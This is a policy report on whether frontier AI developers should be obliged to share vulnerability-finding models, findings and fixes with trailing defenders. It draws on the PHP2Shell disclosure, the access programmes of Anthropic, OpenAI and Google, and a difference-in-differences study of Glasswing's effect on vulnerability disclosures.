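# Whether frontier AI developers should be obliged to share defensive capabilities with trailing defenders

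## What a duty to share would require, and of whom

A duty to share would require frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) by law to give specified kinds of defenders a security advantage before attackers have it. Depending on the law's wording, developers would give these defenders early access to a model, tell them about flaws the model has found, or provide fixes for those flaws.

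The idea of a duty to share responds to a change in how people find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. Finding them used to require scarce specialists. Vulnerability-finding systems, which are AI models with tools for reading and running code, now do much of this work. They can often confirm a flaw by building an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the vulnerability into a working attack. In the months before May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its Mythos Preview model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic estimated that the model had found 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

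Repair went far more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the projects concerned and knew of 97 repairs, according to company figures that Openwall (2026) carried. Some of those reports were presumably recent, so the share repaired has probably risen since. But Anthropic named the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

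PHP is a free programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws that the press named PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history of the more serious flaw.

The flaw was discovered twice, first in 2024, when a PHP developer fixing a problem from an outside audit noticed that a request could hit PHP's memory limit partway through preparing data and leave that data incomplete. PHP might later treat the data as valid and corrupt its own memory. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but nobody found a way. They drafted several repairs, each with a drawback. One might break older programs, another might give attackers a new way to take servers down, and a third required changes from many third-party extension developers.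 The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree, and the work stalled and restarted for months.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP. Twelve days later it reported an exploit that let a stranger run code on a PHP server without logging in, based on a flaw it had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. PHP's developers had known about the vulnerability in 2024 but had no exploit for it, and it became the team's top priority once they did.

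A finder normally confirms a flaw, reports it privately to whoever can repair it (coordinated vulnerability disclosure), and then waits while the recipient confirms it again. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team gives a verdict. AI tools help the team check reports and group duplicates, but a person still makes every decision. AI-assisted research also increases the number of reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and spent time on over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce.

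The fix took much longer than the search. The public release came 71 days after Calif's report, and people worked nights and weekends towards the end. A model can draft a patch in minutes, but the hard part here was deciding which burdens to impose on everybody else's software.

The people who knew about the flaws were under an embargo, an agreement to keep them secret until a set date. Two days before that date, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and the team published the fixes the next day, 21 October. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, as EconoTimes reported in *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Some operators shut down their websites as a precaution, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes the episode as a broken embargo. In *PHP had a rough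 week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) thinks the embargo largely held, because no wave of mass break-ins followed. Both seem right, since TechTarget was describing the disruption and Whittaker the damage.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the patch release. The flaw was therefore a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before a fix is available. Whittaker suggests that someone either stole the details or found the flaw independently.

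A patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and thousands of separate people have to install it. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators had to check on the day of the release whether any of their machines used PHP, find a source for the repaired version and verify that the update had worked. Those running version 8.1 or earlier had no official fix to install, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which follows affected servers across the internet. After the October fix, the maintainers had to correct an incomplete repair in November, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

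AI greatly speeds up discovery and the building of exploits, helps somewhat with confirmation, and has so far done much less for remediation as a whole, which covers everything after discovery that removes the danger. Ee and Kraprayoon came to a similar view in *Beyond Glasswing* (June 2026). They point out that operators have good reason to be slow to apply updates, since a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to repair on average, and several maintainers asked the company to slow its reports down.

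Money changes this, though. Anthropic also reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor in its early-access programme, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in such stories, but the PHP Foundation's experience supports the same conclusion. The foundation says it could not have put several people on the flaw full time without its funding.

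### Why attackers need fewer steps

Vulnerability-finding systems are dual-use, meaning the same capability can serve protection or attack. Calif's exploit proved to the maintainers that the flaw was real, but a criminal could have used the same code to attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that the capability is dual-use and describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may hold an advantage.

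Attackers and defenders have different tasks once they have a working exploit. An attacker can stop there and look for one machine that is still exposed, and an exploit that fails half the time may still be good enough. The defender has to get a repair onto every machine that matters, and may also have to keep third-party extensions running and persuade colleagues to accept the change.

Attackers can also use defenders' work. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and used his own AI agents to find the exploit before the public patch came out. A published fix reveals more than a rumour, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Mass activity against PHP servers began shortly after the October release.

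Attackers have fewer steps to complete, but those steps are not necessarily easy. In the second week after the release, Adrian Sanabria wrote that every public PHP2Shell exploit appeared not to work, while Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders also have advantages, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Checking before release helps a lot with new code, since a flaw caught then needs no embargo or emergency update, but it does little for the decades of code already running.

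The basic argument for early access is that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, so they need to start sooner. Their head start is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' first use of an equal one.

### Who the trailing defenders are

The term "trailing defender" covers very different organisations that protect important systems or code but lack the money, staff or access to use the best security tools.

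A national cyber agency outside the United States may have skilled analysts and the authority to warn a whole country but still lack the model, because a foreign company decides who gets it. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that the first members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, were mostly large American firms, and that OpenAI proposed to admit allied democracies "over time". An agency also owns little of the code and few of the machines it tries to protect. When the PHP fixes came out, the European Union's cybersecurity agency could join a statement announcing them, but it could not install them on other people's servers.

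A small water utility has the opposite problem. It controls the machines, but it has few people who could use a model, and suppliers wrote most of its software. Ee and Kraprayoon list utilities, hospitals and port authorities among organisations that chronically underinvest in security, compete with banks for the same few specialists, and run old systems that they cannot easily interrupt. Obscurity used to protect them, since human attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Security vendors have little reason to build products for such a small, fragmented market. Access to the strongest model would probably change nothing at such a utility, which needs a tool that fits its equipment and an engineer to install it.

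An open-source maintainer is a person or group responsible for accepting changes to freely published software and fixing it. Volunteer maintainers know the code and control the official version, but they lack time. PHP is probably better off than most volunteer projects, but its foundation has only one full-time staff member, as Reuters reported in *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026) reports that the foundation also has 14 contractors, most of them part time, and that the volume of proposed code changes is nearly twice what it was a year earlier. The foundation's director, Barron (2026), wrote in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that even reports that don't amount to vulnerabilities take up a lot of maintainers' time.

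Some maintainers also lack access. In August, open-source developers, including Bitcoin developers, asked AI companies for early access to strong models, as Antipov reported in *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* (2026).

### Models, findings and fixes

A developer can share three different things, and a law that says only "defensive capabilities" leaves open which of them it means.

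- **Use of the model.** The recipient runs the system on its own code or network. This suits an organisation with engineers and source code, such as a large software project or a well-staffed agency. The PHP Foundation had a scan by Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, yet its history credits the decisive reports to Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz, so access on its own guarantees little. Access is also the hardest thing to confine, since a recipient could point the model at somebody else's software.
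- **The vulnerabilities it finds.** The developer runs the search and reports the results. The recipient needs no AI skills, but it does need people to confirm each report and write the repair. A list of unrepaired flaws is also a list of targets, so it matters a great deal who sees it first. OpenAI's five-stage plan for AI-found flaws leaves that choice to the maintainers, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.
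- **Tested fixes.** These come closest to what a water utility can use. Temporary protections belong here too: OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare some for PHP before the flaws became public.

Fixes are the most valuable of these to a weak recipient and the hardest to demand from a developer. OpenAI or Anthropic can write and test a patch for PHP, but only PHP's maintainers can accept it, and then somebody has to package it and every operator has to install it. A statute that obliged developers to "provide fixes" would therefore have to define "fix". A developer could comply alone if the term meant a proposed patch with test results, but if it meant a repaired system, compliance would depend on maintainers, packagers and operators whom the duty does not bind.

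### Sharing is separate from pre-release testing

A duty to share has a different purpose from a duty to let government test a model before release. People often confuse the two, understandably, since a public body might receive an unreleased model under either. Government testers judge whether the model is dangerous, which may lead to safeguards or a delay. Defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

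A developer could fully satisfy a duty to let evaluators test its models while ignoring a duty to equip defenders. For example, it could give a testing institute a month to measure how well a new model breaks into practice targets and write an assessment before release. That alone would not make any water utility safer or get a report to any maintainer. A developer could also give a hundred maintainers early access without letting any official examine the model's risks. OpenAI's policy blueprint separates the two, placing pre-deployment evaluation under its heading on democratic governance and the equipping of defenders under another. A law should do the same, and should say which rule applies when a national cyber agency both tests models and defends networks.

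### The range of positions

Saxe would make strong closed models widely available and monitor them for abuse, so an early-access rule would add little. In voluntary programmes, the developer chooses the recipients. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three access tiers in October 2026, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that weaker defenders can use, and to create a market by committing to buy those that meet a set standard. Melissa Hathaway, whose abstract Schneier reposted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for a coordinated national and international effort to speed up repair. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the companies that run or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. A binding duty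 to share would go furthest, because the law would name the recipients and what they must get, and developers could not decline.

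## What developers already share by choice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each voluntarily let selected defenders use powerful cyber models on better terms than the public gets. This is a form of differential access, which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls selective access a new power centre in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A legal duty to share would be useful only to the extent that it added to these programmes.

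Recipients can get access to a model before its general release (or to one that the developer never releases generally), permission to use a model for more security work, or both. Permission matters because public models refuse many security requests and automated filters block others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from somebody repairing it or somebody planning to break in. Vetted defenders therefore get versions that refuse less. A law that required only "early access" might give defenders a model sooner without reducing its refusals.

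### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two are security vendors (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their lead began before the announcement.

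Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text AI companies bill by). The credits cover only use of the model. Maintainers lack people to check reports and write fixes, and only the $4 million could pay for that work.

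On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They extended it to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A utility serving 30,000 homes would not qualify on that basis, though the company that wrote its control software might. Many of the new partners were suppliers, which makes some sense because one repair at a supplier can protect thousands of customers.

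Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. The new version also covers the stronger Mythos models and has three tiers, with terms that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

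| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

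Every tier requires a paid plan. Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their security work, and organisations must also attest to basic controls on logins and access keys. Red Team Access requires much more. For example, a company's own testing team might have to provide a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of an annual report, as well as proof of its testers' skill. Few small utilities could provide this evidence, but Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

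Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic now conducts an in-depth review of newcomers to that tier with the US government, and operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Organisations that Anthropic chose in April or June therefore have access that similar organisations would now have to qualify for through this review.

Anthropic also created a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund in August. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the fund provides Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, starting with a small number of larger grants. Maintainers would mostly benefit indirectly, through the organisations that win grants.

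### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic, though on a smaller scale. On 5 February 2026 it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who verified their identity could use its models for riskier security work. It separately offered more permissive models by invitation only. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

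Most of the early recipients were already well equipped. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participating companies. Eight are banks or other financial firms, and the rest sell technology or security. Five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners. The first grants went to four specialist firms, including Calif, which later found the PHP flaw. Calif's discovery is a reason to fund specialists, who can do work that volunteer maintainers have no time for.

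Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name in May. In June it limited an updated model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to about 30 partners, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. In August it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and lets approved organisations develop exploits and test systems by attacking them.

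The gap between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%. The test covered only the most attack-like work, so Blue may still be quite useful for checking a patch. But a regulator told that a utility "has Daybreak" would need to ask which tier it has.

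It would also need to distinguish between models. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue users in November had looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but normal safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and the stronger Astra models. OpenAI was working on extending the looser terms for Astra to Blue users.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, is even more restricted. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small group of approved Red customers could use it at first, and that the rest would get access over the following weeks. Later that month, according to the help page, the model still required separate approval.

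### The $1 billion for poorer defenders

OpenAI made its largest offer on 3 September, committing $1 billion to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This is close to a list of trailing defenders, and the offer is the closest voluntary equivalent to what a duty to share would require.

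It is less clear how much of the commitment will reach trailing defenders. It covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months, by about March 2027. That is a short time for a water utility that has to find an engineer, pass an identity check and work out which of its systems it can safely examine. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

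Some of the help includes human support. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public organisations, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders and help them act on what they find. After attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI had also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical assistance.

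About a week after the $1 billion announcement, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. Government entities can also ask for Red, but at full price. By early September, Daybreak as a whole had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI does not say how many were short of money.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. It first offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialist model that is cheaper to run than the largest models, together with CodeMender, a tool that uses the model to write and test fixes. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the programme has more than 650 partners worldwide and gives priority to three groups: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology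 platforms. The announcement gives no price for the model and mentions no subsidy. Google Cloud customers outside the programme can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. A partner may give access only to its internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission), and it must track what those employees do. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team. A hospital network could probably meet these conditions, but a volunteer project with no employees would struggle to show that it had an internal security team.

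Google then used the programme to release its general-purpose models in stages. It began releasing Gemini 4 Argon to selected Fairwind members on 1 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It opened Argon to everyone on 13 October and gave its successor, Carbon, to a subset of defenders on 28 October (KIberblick, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Paying developers and businesses could use Carbon by 10 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

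Defenders had a lead of about 12 days for Argon and 13 for Carbon. That is roughly the average time Anthropic reported for repairing a serious flaw, which leaves no time to install the fix. Vetted defenders kept one advantage after Argon's release, because the version without cyber guardrails remained available only within Fairwind.

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. The clinics don't provide early access to models, but a utility with no security staff may well benefit more from a visit by a person.

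### What recipients may pass on

All three developers restrict who can share access. Google forbids Fairwind partners to share, redistribute or sell it. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to extend it to outside users. Separate OpenAI partners may build the models into their own products, and more than 35 such products and services had appeared by September. Anthropic's programme covers only an organisation's own security work by default. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs further approval, and under the "managed service" option its clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output.

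These limits affect small organisations most. A large bank has its own security team and can use the model directly, but a small utility often depends on a contractor and may benefit only if that contractor has the right approval. A statutory right to access would therefore be of little use to many utilities unless they could exercise it through somebody else.

A partner that cannot share the model might still be free to share what it finds. Glasswing's launch announcement promised that partners would exchange information and best practices "to the extent they're able", and that Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on lessons learned and whatever repairs it could disclose. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it later prove what it knew without revealing the details now. By June, partners were sharing practices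 and using third parties to help check the model's findings, and Anthropic had begun giving trusted security teams its search tools on request. The current verification programme expressly allows members to do independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure.

The phrase "to the extent they're able" in the announcement leaves unclear whether a partner may warn others about a flaw before a fix exists. If a bank in Glasswing found a flaw in a software library that hundreds of other banks used, it could report the flaw to the library's maintainers, but it might not be allowed to warn the other banks. There are decent reasons to forbid early warnings, since each additional person who knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. A law should specify whether such warnings are allowed, and its drafters should ask to see the partner agreements first.

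### The power to refuse

The developer still decides who gets access. OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and it weighs an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last factor could easily favour a security company over a small town's water department. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

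Developers can also change the conditions for people they have already admitted. OpenAI told individual Daybreak users to obtain a physical security key by 1 October or lose access. From 15 December, Anthropic will require stronger logins for Defense Access and stop allowing the long-lived keys that many automated tools rely on. Both changes are sensible because a criminal who stole an account would get the same model with loosened restrictions. But volunteers must spend time and a little money to comply with rules they have no say in.

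Governments can interrupt access as well, as the United States did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Who is served and who is missing

Big American technology, security and finance companies are well served, often by two developers at once. Utilities are now an explicit priority, but the larger ones seem likely to benefit first. The utilities that attended OpenAI's second meeting for the sector in September together served more than half of the US population, which suggests that many were large.

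Open-source maintainers have more ways to get help than they had in April. They can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access or to OpenAI for Blue, and they can register for a share of the $1 billion. OpenAI's Patch the Planet also brings expert reviewers to projects, so maintainers get checked findings and tested patches instead of raw reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 65 projects in the program, and $17 million in credits and direct support for open source more broadly. Patch the Planet is probably the best-designed offer for volunteers, but it reaches few projects compared with the more than 1,000 that Anthropic has scanned. A maintainer who applies alone has to show a government identity document, which will deter some who work under a pseudonym.

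Independent researchers face a firmer barrier, because Anthropic and OpenAI both keep exploit development in tiers that individuals cannot apply for, although OpenAI makes some exceptions. A researcher can use the lower tiers to look for a flaw and help confirm it, but may not get the model to build a full exploit. This can matter, because PHP's known flaw became a priority only after there was a working exploit. The restriction is still defensible, because a lone applicant is harder to vet than a company and works unsupervised.

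Foreign governments have uneven access. Google puts national cyber authorities among its first recipients. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, joined Glasswing in June. OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model to the UK's AI Security Institute, but for evaluation, not network defense. None of these arrangements matches the automatic approval and half-price terms that OpenAI offers American public bodies. A foreign grid operator seeking Anthropic's highest tier would also have to pass a review in which the US government takes part.

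A duty to share might also apply to other developers, and the record of these three companies does not show what Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers offer defenders. A legislator should ask each of them before assuming they offer nothing. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without permission. Such a developer could give defenders a model before publishing it, but after publication it could not choose who uses the model or withdraw access.

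| Group | What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology, security and finance firms | Early places in Glasswing and Trusted Access; higher tiers for those that qualify | Little, apart from automatic access to the newest cyber models |
| Utilities | Defense Access; Daybreak credits and a water pilot; Fairwind places for critical infrastructure | Staff to use the tools; an assured place; a simple way to act through a contractor |
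| Volunteer maintainers | Defense Access; Daybreak Blue and credits; Patch the Planet for 65 projects | Paid time for repairs; a Fairwind route suited to projects without staff |
| Independent researchers | Defense Access; Daybreak Blue | Exploit development, except by special arrangement; a place among Fairwind's priority groups |
| Foreign governments | Fairwind priority; reported Glasswing access for NATO and ENISA | Terms equal to those for US public bodies; independence from US review at Anthropic's top tier |

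## Testing whether early access helps defenders

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with companies that could not get it. Relative to the others, companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is the best evidence so far that early access helps defenders. But the companies with access included Microsoft, Google and Apple, so the study is much weaker evidence about water utilities or volunteer maintainers.

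### The firms and the data

The group with access has 13 firms: Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group has 267 Chinese firms. Mosk chose 27 by name, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, and added every other Chinese vendor with at least one vulnerability in the data.

Chinese firms serve as the comparison group because none of them could have had the model. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models since September 2025. Large Western firms resemble the Glasswing members more closely, but some of them probably got access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, and Anthropic did not publish their names.

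The full dataset contains 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a publicly disclosed flaw, and those 720 come from China's national database. About 12% affect a Glasswing firm. Mosk based the main estimate on vulnerabilities published from October 2025 to September 2026, which gives six months on each side of the April launch.

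### How the comparison works

Mosk used a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change among firms with access and subtracts the change among firms without access over the same months. A simple before-and-after count would mislead because AI tools were improving for everybody in 2026.

Suppose monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 30 to 75 at a firm with access, a factor of 2.5, and from 10 to 12 at a firm without it, a factor of 1.2. Dividing 2.5 by 1.2 gives about 2.1, so the method's estimate would be that access slightly more than doubled disclosures.

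This comparison works only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but the groups did move roughly together beforehand. They did not differ significantly in the months before the partners got the model, and Mosk found no effect when repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

The equation is:

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Access}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

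Here $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products published in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all firms in a given month. $\beta$ is the extra change at firms with access after they received it, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Taking logarithms turns proportional changes into differences, and adding one keeps the logarithm defined in months when a firm published no flaws.

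Mosk estimated $\beta$ at 0.784, which means $1+N$ was multiplied by $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, an increase of about 119%. The average Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, so $1+N$ was about 30, and a 119% increase is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

The estimate is imprecise because there are only 13 treated firms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.19, which corresponds to an effect of about 46% to 229%. The result doesn't depend on any single firm, since the coefficient stays between 0.69 and 0.87 whichever firm is left out.

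### How much of the increase came from early access

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison. The percentages below apply the same conversion to several of Mosk's coefficients.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Same firms, with a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws | 1.136 | +211% |
| Same firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own earlier growth trend | 0.687 | +99% |
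| Same firms, separating out the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 only | 0.339 | +40% |
| Pretend launch a year earlier | −0.034 | −3% |

The Opus 4.6 result matters most for a duty to share. Anthropic released that model to the public in February, and Chinese firms could not use it either. Some of the 119% therefore reflects access to Anthropic's ordinary products, which a defender elsewhere could buy. The adjustment probably goes too far, though, because it attributes March's rise to Opus when launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

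The 40% figure looks much weaker and is only marginally significant, but it covers just the first two months of access, when the Chinese comparison also gives fairly small effects (about 27% and 68%). At least one of the 26 comparison firms also had the model, since Anthropic was already reporting Cloudflare's results with Mythos Preview in May. Others may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that got it in April. If access led these firms to publish more flaws, the 40% is too low.

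A legislator wants to know how much a restricted model adds to the models already on sale. The 40% and 63% estimates are probably closer to that added benefit than the headline figure is, because Western defenders without Glasswing access still had good public models.

Another difficulty is that outsiders found many of the extra flaws. The firms' own teams went from about 4 published finds per firm each month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped them. But reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 to 54, and nearly doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Most of those outsiders received nothing from Glasswing. Some may have worked for other members, because a Google researcher who finds a flaw in Microsoft's code counts as an outsider. Most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024, and many of them may have been using public AI tools.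 Mosk attributes about a third of the rise to internal teams, or two fifths after counting uncredited flaws listed in a vendor's own notices.

The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The firms were not publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

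The benefits were uneven, however. Google went from about 70 published flaws a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft went from about 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation, the member closest to volunteer maintainers, published about 16 a month in the six months before it got access, 13 a month in April and May, and fewer than 10 a month after that. One organisation's count is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that open-source projects benefited as much as Google did.

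### Whether fixes slowed down

Doubling discovery could have swamped the people who write fixes. Mosk looked for this in two places.

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. After getting access, Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing these flaws relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before getting access, they fixed only 28% of the flaws within 90 days.

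The other test covers Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package other people's software and pass on the fixes. Their security teams had no access to the model, but they still shipped fixes for Glasswing vulnerabilities in a median of one day, and the share they fixed within 90 days did not fall measurably.

Both tests leave out flaws that are still secret. A company could fix its published flaws promptly while hundreds of undisclosed ones remained unfixed, and the public record would not show the backlog. Mosk accepts this and suggests that the capacity to make fixes may already limit what firms disclose. The data also don't show whether customers installed the fixes.

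### What happened to attacks

Disclosing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked the flaws against two catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

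The exploitation rate, the share of published flaws that attackers use, can fall because a firm publishes more flaws. If a firm publishes 300 flaws and attackers use 6, the rate is 2%. If it then publishes 600 and attackers still use 6, the rate halves, but its customers face just as many attacks as before. A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer that cites a falling rate as proof that early access stopped attacks.

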